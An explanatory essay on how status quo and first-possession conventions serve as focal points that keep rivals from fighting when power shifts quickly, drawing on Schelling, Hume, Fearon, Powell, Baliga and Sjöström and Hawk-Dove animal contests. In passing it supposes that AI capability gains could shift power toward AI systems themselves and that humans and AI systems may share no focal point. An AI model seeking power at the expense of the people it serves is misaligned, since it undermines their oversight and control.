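# Status quo and first possession as focal points under rapid shifts in power

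## What focal points, first possession and shifts in power are

A focal point is an outcome on which several parties converge because each expects the others to expect it. Bargaining theory uses the idea to help explain how rivals avoid fighting. Suppose two parties claim the same valley, and a war over it would badly harm both. Each would accept many different borders rather than fight, even though moving the border a mile north would please one and annoy the other. Wanting peace is therefore not enough for them to agree on a border, and if each holds out for a little more, they may fight over a strip that neither thinks is worth a war.

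Rivals often settle on whatever division already exists, or let whoever reached an unclaimed place first keep it. These habits need no court or police force if each side expects the other to go along. Neither habit directly depends on who is stronger. That could matter a great deal when one side's strength grows fast, though it may not matter much while both sides' strength stays roughly constant.

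### Schelling's account of focal points

The standard account of focal points comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He started with people who have identical interests and only need to match each other's choices without talking. In one example, a man and his wife lose each other in a department store. He can't simply predict where she will go, because that depends on where she thinks he will go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on. They can solve this only if some place is so obvious that each can be confident the other finds it obvious too. Schelling thought that what makes a place obvious is mostly its prominence and uniqueness. A "lost and found" desk is a good meeting place if the store has only one, but if it has three, the couple could go to different desks.

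The same thing happens when interests conflict. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders each want as much territory as possible without a clash. Without communicating, each must draw on a map the line that his troops will occupy. If the lines overlap, the troops fight. They also fight if the lines leave a gap, because the empty ground is unstable. The map has several roads but only one river. Schelling tried the puzzle on an admittedly unscientific sample, and 14 of the 22 people who played one commander drew their line exactly along the river, as did 14 of those who played the other. The remaining 15 people drew 14 different lines between them. If we paired players from the two sides at random, only about two pairs in five would have avoided a clash. Among the players who ignored the river, 55 of the 56 possible pairings would have ended in one.

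Another of Schelling's games closely resembles a property dispute. One player gets a sheet of paper with an "X" on it and the other gets a blank sheet. Each may leave the sheet alone or change it. If exactly one sheet ends up with an "X", its holder wins $3 and the other player wins $2; otherwise neither wins anything. Most players on both sides left their sheets alone, including 14 of the 19 who started with the blank one and so accepted the smaller prize. Schelling attributed this to the status quo being more obvious than change. The player with the blank sheet goes along because he knows that the other expects him to, and because he has no way to coordinate on anything better.

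Schelling thought that focal points still matter when the parties can talk and propose any terms they like. Most bargains have a range of outcomes that both parties prefer to no agreement (the bargaining range, whose limits depend on each side's chance of winning a fight and on what fighting costs). Within that range each side would concede more if it had to, and the other side usually knows this. Finding an outcome acceptable therefore gives a party no reason to stop there, and it needs a point at which it can plausibly hold firm. Someone who has been demanding 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm, but if he retreats to 49 the other side will assume that he is going to keep conceding. Troops can likewise expect the enemy to believe that they will make a stand if they fall back to a river, but not if they fall back to fifty yards behind it.

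This is why Schelling thought bargainers are strongly drawn to the *status quo ante*, the position before the dispute began, and to natural boundaries. They return to old borders "whatever their current relevance", and even to parallels of latitude, as in Korea. Another of his examples was the Formosa Strait, between mainland China and Taiwan. The water made attack harder, but also meant that any crossing would plainly end the tacit agreement, whereas movement on land is always a matter of degree.

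Schelling drew two conclusions that bear on rivals of unequal strength. He suspected that a focal point gives one side bargaining power rather than merely reflecting the existing balance, so that a cynic could often predict a settlement just from how obvious it was. He also thought that parties may keep to a limit even if it means accepting a limited defeat, because they may not find another limit in time if they break it.

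Schelling's polling covers only cases in which the players could not freely communicate, so it does not directly test how focal points work in open negotiations. For those, he relied on an analogy with the silent cases and on his observation that negotiated settlements often land on round numbers, equal shares and precedents. He also found that focal points are easy to disrupt. When he asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a tax of $25, most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most split it equally. A party that dislikes the obvious outcome therefore has a reason to complicate the question, and it can often do this when the question is who held something first.

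### Hume on why possession settles ownership

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had explained property along similar lines more than two centuries earlier, in Book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. External goods are scarce, and anyone can carry them off without damaging them. Hume argued in *Of the origin of justice and property* that people deal with this danger by adopting a convention that lets each person keep what he has in peace. He compared them to two men who row a boat in time without having exchanged any promises, because each expects the other to pull too. In the same way, each person respects the others' possessions only because he expects them to respect his. This convention grows slowly, as people repeatedly experience the trouble that follows from breaking it.

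So far this establishes that possession should be stable, but not who should possess what. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, Hume rejected giving each thing to the person who can make the best use of it, because a thing may suit several people equally well and people are too partial to judge such claims calmly. Such a rule would restart the quarrels it was meant to end. People need rules they can apply without weighing anybody's merits, and Hume thought they base such rules mainly on possession.

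In Hume's account, each person keeps what he holds when a society is founded, a rule called *present possession*. People readily agree to it because they grow attached to what they have long enjoyed and do not much miss what they never had. Hume confined the rule to the founding because, if it continued to apply, thieves could keep whatever they stole. Afterwards, an unowned thing goes to the first person to take it (*first possession*, or "occupation"). People dislike leaving ownership in suspense, since that invites violence, and the first possession attracts the most attention. If they passed over the first possessor, they would have no better reason to choose any later one. Over the years, people lose track of who came first, and *long possession* then gives a sufficient title. A present holder can therefore defeat the first possessor, but only after holding the thing for a long time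 without interruption. Hume also discussed inheritance and accession, by which the owner of a garden also owns its fruit.

Hume granted that public interest supports most of these rules, but he suspected that they are "principally fix'd by the imagination". He argued that when two things are already closely related, the mind likes to complete the union by adding another relation. Property is a lasting and secure kind of possession, so we naturally attach it to existing possession. His example was a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard who quarrel over three bottles of wine, one Rhenish, one Burgundy and one port. An umpire who wanted to look impartial would give each man the wine of his own country, even though nobody supposes that the German needs Rhenish more than the others do.

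Schlicht (1995), in *Hume's Counterpoint*, separates this argument into a strand about usefulness and a strand about psychology. Usefulness explains why people want some settled rule, and the imagination explains which rule they arrive at. Schelling's account is very similar in structure, and he too wrote that finding the key to a coordination problem may depend on imagination more than on logic. The main difference is that Hume derives the choice of rule from how a single mind associates ideas, while for Schelling a person's own associations matter only as a guide to what the other party will expect. Later economists have combined the two accounts. Sugden (2005), in *Property*, took up Hume's claim and asked whether self-enforcing rules of property could evolve among self-interested people without formal law, and Roger Myerson extended Schelling's idea to rival claimants, property rights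 and boundaries.

On this view, an owner has no claim to property apart from the convention. In the rival Lockean tradition, people have natural rights to property that hold whether or not anyone else observes them. Lindsay (2021), in *A Defense of Humean Property Theory*, defends Hume's approach against that tradition and stresses that Humean rights do not rest on moral entitlements that predate institutions. If Hume is right, it matters a great deal whether the other side still expects to respect an owner's holdings.

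### Status quo, first possession and the disagreement point

Discussions of bargaining easily run together three things:

- The *status quo* is the division of holdings in force now, whatever its origin.
- *First possession* is the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first.
- The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if bargaining fails.

One of Schelling's puzzles pulls them apart. One person loses $16 and another finds it. Under the rules of the house, the loser cannot have his money back until the two agree on a reward, and the finder may keep only what the loser agrees to give him. If they fail to agree, the house takes everything. The status quo is that the finder has the money. First possession favours the loser, who had it before the finder did. And at the disagreement point both of them get nothing. (If the money counted as abandoned, first possession would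 favour the finder instead, so nobody can apply that rule until people agree on what is unowned.)

In Schelling's version, the loser offers $2, the finder demands half, and a mediator then suggests $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder. All 15 people who played the game wrote down the mediator's figures. The status quo and first possession are possible focal points, but sometimes another is more conspicuous, as the mediator's suggestion was here. The disagreement point, by contrast, sets the least that each party will accept, since nobody should agree to a deal that leaves him worse off than no deal.

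In ordinary haggling, the status quo is the same as the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. If you walk away from a market stall, you keep your money and the trader keeps the rug. Schelling contrasted this with strikes, price wars and extortion, in which one side threatens damage if it does not get its way. Armed rivals often face such threats. When one refuses a demand, the other may attack, and what each gets then depends on the fight rather than on what each held before.

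The two possession rules also benefit different parties. A rule that protects the status quo favours present holders, however they came by their holdings, while first possession of unclaimed things favours whoever moves fastest. Hume retold an old example in which two Greek colonies hear that a nearby city stands empty, and each sends a messenger to check. Finding the report true, the messengers race to the gates to claim the city for their colonies. The slower man, seeing that he will lose, throws his spear into the gate before his rival arrives. Hume thought that no one could settle whether the spear or the runner took the city, but no one in the story doubts that it should go to the quicker party. Larger groups can also claim more. According to Hume, one man who lands on a small desert island acquires all of it, but on an island the size of Great Britain he acquires only the part he occupies,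 while a large colony would acquire the whole. A party whose capabilities are growing can therefore respect every existing holding and still pull ahead, as long as valuable things remain unclaimed.

### Power and shifts in power

A party's *power* here means the probability, written *p*, that it would win if the parties fought. If one side would win seven times in ten, its power is 0.7 and its rival's is 0.3. Wealth, prestige and influence, which are part of power in the everyday sense, count here only so far as they affect this probability. A *power shift* is a change in *p* over time. Economic growth or a new weapon can cause one. Gains in AI capability might also shift power toward the state or company that controls the AI systems, or toward the systems themselves.

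Power can shift while holdings stay the same. Suppose the two parties in the valley each held half of it when each had an even chance of winning a war. Ten years later, one of them would win eight times in ten, but the fence has not moved, so the division no longer matches power. The old division may still survive as a focal point based on possession, the parties may revise it peacefully, or they may go to war. It is important to distinguish these outcomes because a border can move a long way without a war, and even when a border stays put, the stronger side might now gain by attacking.

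The old division may last because the river is just as conspicuous after one army has doubled in size, and both sides still know it is the obvious place to stop. The stronger side may also struggle to find an equally obvious alternative. If it demands 80 per cent of the valley because its chance of winning is 80 per cent, the weaker side may expect it to demand 85 per cent next year.

But Schelling and Hume both limited their accounts. Schelling's focal points pick out one outcome from among those that both parties prefer to a breakdown, so they cannot make a party accept an outcome that it thinks worse than fighting. *Possession* (Sugden 2005) makes the related point that states needed a generally acceptable way of dividing the oil and gas under the North Sea because most of them could harm most of the others. In *Of Justice*, a later work, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us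 who were too weak ever to resist or to make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that they could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." He added that their superiority over the American Indians had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in this position and to throw off all restraints of justice.

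Neither author says how much inequality a possession rule can withstand in the wide range between rough equality and complete helplessness. Hume remarked only, in *Of the objects of allegiance*, that when long possession, present possession and the other titles to a throne conflict, soldiers are more likely to settle the matter than lawyers or philosophers.

A rapid shift in power makes the problem harder. Hume's conventions gain their force gradually, through repeated experience, and Schelling doubted that parties who had broken one limit could count on finding another before the conflict widened. Two countries whose relative power shifts over a century have time to get used to a new division. If the same shift takes five years, they may lose the old focal point before they have a new one. Some parties may have no focal point to begin with. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has claimed that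 this is true of humans and AI systems.

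## How far power can move before the existing division fails

Political scientists have built a model that lets us calculate how unequal two parties can become before the stronger one stops respecting what the weaker one holds. They built it to explain why states ever fight, when war destroys things they could have divided between them.

### The range of divisions that both sides prefer to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each of them ($50 minus $20), and both would prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. Because fighting is costly, there is a range of splits that both prefer to war even if one side is much stronger than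 the other.

The same reasoning applies to land. Suppose A and B divide a valley worth 1 in total. A holds a share *q* and B holds the rest, 1 − *q*. If they fight, A wins the whole valley with probability *p*, and the war costs them *cA* and *cB* respectively. Fighting is then worth *p* − *cA* to A and 1 − *p* − *cB* to B. A has no reason to fight as long as *q* ≥ *p* − *cA*, and B has none as long as 1 − *q* ≥ 1 − *p* − *cB*. Together these conditions mean that the existing division survives while

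*q* − *cB* ≤ *p* ≤ *q* + *cA*.

Fearon takes *p* as given and shows that both sides would accept any share for A between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB*, which is the bargaining range. If we instead take the existing division, *q*, as given and let *p* move, the *margin* is how far *p* can shift before one side prefers fighting to keeping *q*.

Suppose A holds 30 per cent of the valley and a war would cost each side a tenth of the valley's value. The division survives while A's chance of winning is between 0.2 and 0.4. If that chance starts at 0.3, it reaches 0.4 after ten months if it rises by one percentage point a month, or after two months if it rises by five. If A's chance had instead been 0.21 when the two sides drew the border, it could have risen by 19 points before A gained anything by attacking.

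Costs here are measured as shares of the value at stake. A war that costs A $10 billion has a *cA* of 0.1 if the valley is worth $100 billion. If an oil discovery doubles the valley's value, *cA* falls to 0.05 and A's margin halves, although nobody has become stronger. The cost of keeping the peace can also shrink the margin. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), points out that a state may have to pay for an army every year to deter its rival, and that it could stop paying if it eliminated the rival. If this upkeep takes 0.05 of the valley's value from A, holding 30 per cent of the valley is worth only 0.25 to A, and A's limit falls from 0.4 to 0.35.

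Powell mostly assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction *d* of the territory, so A gains by fighting once *p*(1 − *d*) exceeds *q*. The smaller a side's share, the less its chance of winning must exceed that share before it gains by fighting, because it bears the destruction only if it wins. If war destroys a fifth of the valley, a side that holds 30 per cent gains by fighting once its chance of winning passes 0.375, while a side that holds 70 per cent needs a chance above 0.875.

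Fearon shows that an advantage to attacking first also narrows the range. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by five percentage points, A's limit in the valley falls to 0.35, which A reaches whether in five months or in one. With a ten-point advantage, no margin is left. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself, since even in July 1914 leaders didn't reason that someone was bound to attack regardless of what diplomats agreed.

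So far both sides have known *p*, but they may not, especially if it is changing. Just before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side's chances were even. Such a disagreement can close the range. In the valley, the range closes if A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than 0.2, the sum of the two costs. If *p* is rising by five points a month, this happens when A's estimate is up to date and B's is more than four months old.

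The model also treats every war as a fight for the whole territory, but the political scientists Kenneth Schultz and Hein Goemans have stressed that states usually claim only part of it.

### The gap between holdings and power

International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether peace is more stable when power is evenly balanced or when one state dominates, and statistical studies have found evidence for both views. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, argued that peace depends on how closely the division of benefits matches the division of power. If one state has nine-tenths of both the power and the territory, neither it nor its weak neighbour has much to gain from war. But two equally powerful states may well fight if one of them holds nine-tenths of the territory. If this is right, a study that measures how evenly power is spread should also measure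 how benefits are divided.

In Powell's model, two states take turns proposing a division, and each can accept the other's proposal, reject it and make another, or attack. A state is *dissatisfied* if it would rather fight than live with the status quo. At most one of the two can be dissatisfied, because a costly war cannot make both better off on average. If neither is dissatisfied, the status quo stays in place, since neither can credibly threaten to fight over it. If one is dissatisfied and the other knows how much would satisfy it, the other offers just that much.

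War becomes possible when the satisfied state doesn't know its rival's cost of war. Suppose B's own cost is 0.1, but B knows only that A's cost is between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. A's average cost is still 0.1, but A's existing 30 per cent share is now at risk of being challenged as soon as A's chance of winning passes 0.3, because A's cost might be close to zero. When A's chance is 0.33, there is a 15 per cent probability that A prefers war to its present share. B could remove the danger by giving up three points of territory, but most of the time it would be conceding territory to an opponent that was never going to attack. B does best to concede nothing until A's chance reaches 0.35. After that, its best offer is a share five points below A's chance of winning, which leaves a 25 per cent probability of war.

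In Powell's model, the probability of war is zero while the gap between benefits and power is small, and generally increases as the gap grows. He held power constant and compared different balances of power, so the model doesn't show what happens as a single balance shifts. He took up shifting power in his book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) and again in the 2006 article.

### Finding a new division

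When the old division fails, a new one that is better than war still exists. If A's chance of winning has reached 0.5, A insists on at least 0.4 of the valley. By conceding that much, B keeps 0.6, whereas fighting would be worth only 0.4 to it. The difference is again the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting, and Powell shows that B gains from conceding no matter how much territory it has to give up.

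The two sides still have to agree on where to move it. In the valley example, the acceptable divisions change with A's strength as follows:

| A's chance of winning | Acceptable shares for A | Old division (A has 30%) | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% to 40% | Acceptable to both | B would rather fight |
| 0.4 | 30% to 50% | At A's limit | At B's limit |
| 0.5 | 40% to 60% | A would rather fight | Acceptable to both |
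| 0.6 | 50% to 70% | A would rather fight | At A's limit |
| 0.8 | 70% to 90% | A would rather fight | A would rather fight |

A focal point helps only if it lies inside the acceptable range, and a river at the 30 per cent line is no longer inside it when A's chance of winning is 0.5. An equal split happens to become acceptable just as the old division fails. If the range instead ran from 52 to 72 per cent, the two sides would have to choose among 60 per cent, two-thirds, a hill within the range and many other lines, none of which stands out as much as an equal split.

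A division in proportion to military strength is always available as an alternative to the existing one. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note in *Causes of War* that such a division leaves each side better off than fighting. It needs no outside enforcement if neither side gains from striking first. But it is a poor focal point unless both sides can see their relative strength. The line also has to move whenever relative strength changes, so it lacks the finality that Schelling thought a stopping place needs.

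All of this is harder when power shifts quickly. The range in the example is 20 points wide, so no fixed division can stay inside it for longer than *p* takes to rise by 20 points. That is 20 months at one point a month and four months at five points a month. Even if the parties quickly agree on an equal split, they may have to start looking for its replacement almost at once.

### Revising the division slice by slice

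Sometimes what the parties are dividing is itself a source of strength. Whoever holds the Golan Heights, for example, is better placed to fight over the land below. A side that gives up some territory may face a stronger opponent with further demands. Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. It seems to follow that the weaker side should fight at once rather than make the first concession.

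*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that two sides bargaining over territory never fight if their strength changes smoothly with the territory they hold. In the model, side A announces a new division in every period, and side B either accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so A can't use a new gain in a war over that same gain. Each period, A asks for the slice that leaves B indifferent between war now and one more period of peace followed by the same choice from a weaker position.

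Suppose that A's chance of winning always equals its share of the land, that each side values next year's income at a fraction δ = 0.9 of this year's, and that a war would cost B as much as the whole territory yields in a year. Each slice is then *cB*(1 − δ)², or 1 × 0.1² = 0.01. A takes one percentage point of the territory every year, so if it starts with 30 per cent, it has everything after 70 years. If each extra point of land adds only half a point to A's chance of winning (say *p* = 0.25 + 0.5*x* when A holds *x*, over most of the range), A's yearly gains shrink towards zero as its share approaches 70 per cent. When territory has little effect on the odds, which Fearon calls "defense dominance", he finds that the two sides reach a rough balance from almost any starting point. If territory has a large effect, the side that begins with more ends up with nearly all of it.

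In the first of these examples, A's 30 per cent share matched its 30 per cent chance of winning, so A had no reason to start a war over the old division. B lost the valley anyway, because A kept moving the line a point at a time and one more point was never worth a war to B. So even a division inside the bargaining range is safe only if something stops each side from taking a little more. A focal point can do this if A knows that B will resist any crossing of the line, however small, because B expects further crossings to follow.

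The peaceful outcome depends on power shifting in small steps. Fearon observes that a river or mountain range may give a sudden military advantage to whoever controls both sides of it, and B may then fight rather than let A across. An obvious boundary can therefore also be an especially dangerous place to make a concession. In Fearon's model, a jump in power of any size can cause war if both sides care a great deal about the future. Powell traced this to the assumption that war has a fixed cost, which becomes trivial next to a long enough stream of future income. If war instead destroys a fraction *d* of that income, only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) guarantees war, which is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth.

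Fearon adds that if the territory can be divided only into large pieces, the smallest possible concession may be too large for B to accept. The status quo then persists unless A is willing to go to war for more. Focal points could have the same effect even when land is perfectly divisible. If the parties believe they can hold firm only at a few conspicuous lines, they can't revise their border by one per cent a year.

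### When power jumps

The declining side has more reason to fight when power shifts quickly from outside causes, such as economic growth or a new weapon. Suppose A and B divide a pie worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 today and will be 0.8 tomorrow. Whoever wins a war today takes both pies, and a war on either day costs each side 0.1.

If B fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole first pie today, worth 1. Tomorrow B would probably lose a war, so it could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting. If A can then make a final offer, it will offer B no more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, so B attacks today.

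A would like to prevent this, because war today is worth only 0.5 to it. It could promise to respect B's old share of 0.7 on both days, which would give B 1.4, more than B would get from war. But tomorrow A would get 0.3 by keeping the promise and 0.8 − *cA* by fighting, so it would keep the promise only if *cA* were at least 0.5, and B knows that *cA* is 0.1.

The value of waiting for B depends on who makes the final offer tomorrow. If B makes it, B can offer A only what A would get from war, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and keep 0.3. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, the same as fighting. If A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 instead, B can keep at most 0.2 tomorrow, for a total of 1.2, so it fights whoever makes the final offer.

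Powell's general condition is that war is unavoidable if the rising side's value for war increases from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets as much as it could by fighting now. In the example the surplus is 2 − 0.5 − 1.3 = 0.2. A jump to 0.8 raises A's value for war from 0.5 to 0.7, an increase equal to the surplus. A jump to 0.9 raises it to 0.8, an increase of 0.3, which is more than the surplus. When the future is long and both sides are patient, the condition is that *p* rises by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) in one period. Powell finds the same mechanism behind first-strike advantages, since a side that passes up the chance to attack gives that chance to its opponent.

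Whether the existing division survives depends on how far power moves before the two sides can revise their bargain. If war destroys a fifth of the total, the critical shift is again 25 points. Power moves that far in five months at five points a month, and in just over two years at one point a month. Rivals that renegotiate once a year would therefore be safe at the slower rate but in serious danger at the faster one.

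A focal point can sometimes decide whether there is a war. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise to 0.75 instead of 0.8. Tomorrow's bargaining range then gives B between 0.15 and 0.35. Even if A gives B all of today's pie, B will wait only if it expects at least 0.3 tomorrow. It will therefore wait if both sides expect to settle on a third for B, but attack if they expect to settle on a quarter. To keep the peace when B expects a third, A still has to give up almost all of today's pie, much more than B's old share of 70%. If both sides insist on the old 70–30 division today, B can get at most 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05 by waiting, so it attacks, because fighting is worth 1.3. Keeping strictly to the existing division can therefore cause a war that a temporary departure from it would have prevented.

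In this case B attacks while A's share still matches its power exactly, because the old division is going to fail later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started in this way, as a preventive war rather than a war of conquest.

### Losing confidence in a division that still fits

A division can also break down because each side doubts that the other still treats it as binding. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses a game in which two sides hold shares of a territory and each may challenge the status quo by claiming more. If neither does, nothing changes. If both do, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and the challenger may have a first-mover advantage. Challenging also brings harms such as sanctions and lost reputation, and neither side knows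 how large these would be for the other.

Suppose each side holds half of the valley. Losing that half would lower a side's payoff by 0.75, but winning the other half would raise it by only 0.25, because a side values extra land less the more it already has. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. If both challenge, each has an even chance of taking everything. A lone challenger would win 95 per cent of the time, so the other side gives up its land without a fight.

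A side that must give up 0.3 to challenge would gain only 0.25 in return if its rival left the line alone. It therefore prefers the existing division even to getting the whole valley unopposed. But if its rival is going to challenge, it would lose 0.75 by staying put and 0.65 on average by challenging as well. It does better to challenge if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

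Such fears reinforce each other. Suppose the costs of challenging are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. One side in six has a cost below 0.25 and challenges regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Sides with slightly higher costs then find it worthwhile to challenge too, which frightens some others into challenging. In the end, a third of all sides challenge, half of them only because they fear that their rivals will. The probability of war rises from 1 in 36 to 1 in 9, although nobody's military strength has changed.

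Baliga and Sjöström do not model focal points, but their cost of challenging is a reasonable measure of how binding a side considers the border. They say that people who think the status quo is unjust may get some satisfaction from challenging it, which lowers the cost. If A's power has grown and B is unsure whether A still thinks the old border is fair, B is also unsure whether A's cost has fallen. In this way, the border can stop restraining the two sides well before *p* reaches the limit of the range.

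Doubt about the old division makes conflict more likely only if war does fairly little damage and moving first is a large advantage. If war is very damaging, the game resembles chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A side that expects a challenge is more likely to back down, so doubt tends to produce a peaceful transfer. Baliga and Sjöström find a similar pattern when one side's power grows. If holdings matched strength to begin with, a small increase makes conflict more likely, because the rising side becomes bolder faster than its rival becomes more cautious. A large enough increase makes conflict less likely again, because the weaker side gives way.

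They also find that players have a reason to hold back, because whatever a side takes today becomes tomorrow's status quo, and the loser will be keener to challenge it. In their numerical example, players who care only about the present challenge 20 per cent of the time, but when the same players give full weight to a second round, neither challenges in the first. A strong side that starts with a very small share is less restrained, because it has a lot to gain and little to lose.

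### Whether focal points do any work in these models

One could object that the focal point has no effect in most of these models. In Fearon's slicing model, A always demands the most B will accept, whether or not there is a river nearby. The model has only one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which neither side would gain by departing alone, so a focal point has no alternatives to select among. Letting both sides make offers doesn't necessarily change this, since Powell's 1996 model does so and still has only one outcome. Fearon also argues that his main results hold for almost any bargaining procedure in which each side can fight instead of accepting a deal.

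These results depend on assumptions that often don't hold in real bargaining. No rule gives one of two hostile states the right to make a final offer. Powell calls his unique outcome surprising, because bargaining games in which a party with private information can make offers usually have many equilibria. When Fearon extends his results to other procedures, he considers only paths that avoid war and always move the border in the same direction, which leaves out cases where the parties fail to coordinate. Baliga and Sjöström get a single equilibrium by assuming that each side is quite uncertain about the other. If both knew each other's costs, there could be several equilibria, and the theory wouldn't predict which side backs down.

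That many equilibria exist doesn't prove that parties use focal points to choose among them. Powell considers failed coordination a weak explanation of war unless someone has a convincing theory of how parties select an equilibrium. Fearon discusses a situation in which each side would attack only if it expected the other to. He finds it far-fetched that two states able to talk would fail to avoid war if coordination were their only problem. Schelling offered a theory of selection, but he tested it on people who could not communicate. Fearon's doubt seems strongest when power shifts slowly and the parties have years to talk, and weaker when a new division may be out of date before they finish negotiating it.

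The limits of the range depend on what each side could get by fighting, not on who makes the offers, so this dispute does not affect them. Biologists have derived a comparable limit for animals, which settle most contests over territory even though they cannot make offers.

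## Animal contests: owners, intruders and unequal strength

In many species, animals that hold a territory usually keep it when an intruder arrives, often without a serious fight. Biologists began to explain this with game theory in the 1970s, and some of their ideas seem to have come from the study of nuclear war. According to Leimar and McNamara's *Game theory in biology* (2023), George Price, one of the founders of the field, was well informed about Cold War theories of deterrence such as Schelling's. Natural selection can establish a convention without any animal having thought of it, because a behavior spreads if the animals that adopt it leave more offspring.

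### The Hawk-Dove game

Suppose two equally strong animals meet at a territory that only one of them can have. Winning the territory is worth *V*, measured in extra offspring, and losing a fight costs *C*. Each animal can either fight until it wins or is injured (Hawk), or display and run away if the other attacks (Dove). Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining *V* or losing *C*, so they get (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the territory, and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves settle the matter without injury, and each gets *V*/2 on average. If *V* = 4 and *C* = 6, the average payoffs are:

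| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −1 | 4 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 2 |

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if no rare alternative can do better once the whole population has adopted it. Neither Hawk nor Dove is stable, because a single Hawk among Doves gets 4 while the Doves get 2 from each other, and a single Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks get −1. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) show in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that animals that ignore all differences between themselves will end up playing Hawk with probability *V*/*C*, which is two-thirds in this example. Two Hawks then meet and fight in four encounters out of nine, and each animal gets only 0.67 per encounter on average.

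Now suppose the animals notice who was there first. Under the owner-respecting rule, an animal plays Hawk if it owns the territory and Dove if it is the intruder. An animal could break this rule in two ways:

- As an intruder, it could fight an owner that fights back. It would get (*V* − *C*)/2 = −1 instead of the 0 it gets by leaving.
- As an owner, it could merely display to an intruder that is also only displaying. It would get *V*/2 = 2 instead of 4.

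Both changes make it worse off, so the rule is stable. The second change always does, and the first does whenever *C* exceeds *V*. If animals are owners in half of their encounters, they get an average of 2 per encounter, three times as much as when they ignored ownership, and none is injured.

The owner doesn't have to be stronger or value the territory more for this to work. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real difference between two animals is completely unrelated to strength and value, but they described an experiment by the zoologist Hans Kummer that comes close. Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while another male watched. He then let in the second male, who avoided a fight and left the female with the first. Kummer later swapped the males' roles and repeated the experiment with another female, and again the first arrival kept the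 female. Each male had given way to the other, so a fixed difference in strength can't explain both results. However, the first male may have valued the female slightly more each time because he had already put effort into bonding with her.

### Why the opposite rule is rare

The same reasoning supports a rule under which the intruder fights and the owner gives way. An owner that resisted would get −1 instead of 0, so this rule is also stable whenever *C* exceeds *V*. Yet Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two species in which intruders systematically displace owners. One is a social spider, though other researchers have questioned that example, and the other is the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity.

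John Maynard Smith suggested that animals following this rule would keep displacing one another and never have time to breed. Another explanation is that owners usually differ from intruders in ways that help them. They may have won the territory because they are strong, or they may value it more because they have explored it and built a nest there. Maynard Smith and Parker found that such differences strongly affect how a rule gets started. In a population that ignores differences in value, a mutant that persists when it has more to gain can spread, but one that persists when it has less to gain cannot. The second mutant's rule would be stable if everyone followed it, but it is unlikely to evolve.

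### Unequal strength

If an intruder wins with probability *x*, fighting an owner that resists is worth *xV* − (1 − *x*)*C* to it, while leaving is worth nothing. Fighting therefore pays when *xV* > (1 − *x*)*C*, which rearranges to

*x* > *C*/(*V* + *C*).

With *V* = 4 and *C* = 6, the threshold is 0.6. An intruder with a 50% chance of winning loses 1 on average by fighting, while one with a 70% chance gains 1. Maynard Smith and Parker derived an equivalent condition for contests between animals of different sizes, and found that a rule under which the larger animal gives way can be stable as long as the larger animal's chance of winning is below this threshold.

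This threshold plays the same role as the margin in the war model. An intruder that starts out equal to the owner can become ten percentage points more likely to win before it has any reason to attack. But the animals can't divide the territory, so the owner can't keep the peace by giving up part of it.

Passing the threshold doesn't have to cause a fight, because the owner's best choice changes too. If the intruder wins seven times in ten and is certain to attack, resisting is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3 to the owner, so the owner does better to leave. When both animals know *x*, the only stable outcome above 0.6 is that the intruder takes the territory peacefully, and the only one below 0.4 is that the owner keeps it. Both outcomes are stable between 0.4 and 0.6, and a convention can decide who gets the territory only in this range.

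The width of this range is (*C* − *V*)/(*C* + *V*). If *C* were 36 instead of 6, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.9, and weak owners could keep their territories against much stronger intruders. If *C* fell close to *V*, which is 4, the range would almost disappear. Respect for ownership can therefore survive a large shift in strength only if losing a fight does far more harm than the territory is worth.

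*The role of asymmetries in animal contests* (Hammerstein, 1979) developed the theory for contests in which the animals differ in several ways at once, as when the owner is smaller than the intruder. Ownership can still settle such a contest if the intruder's chance of winning is below the threshold.

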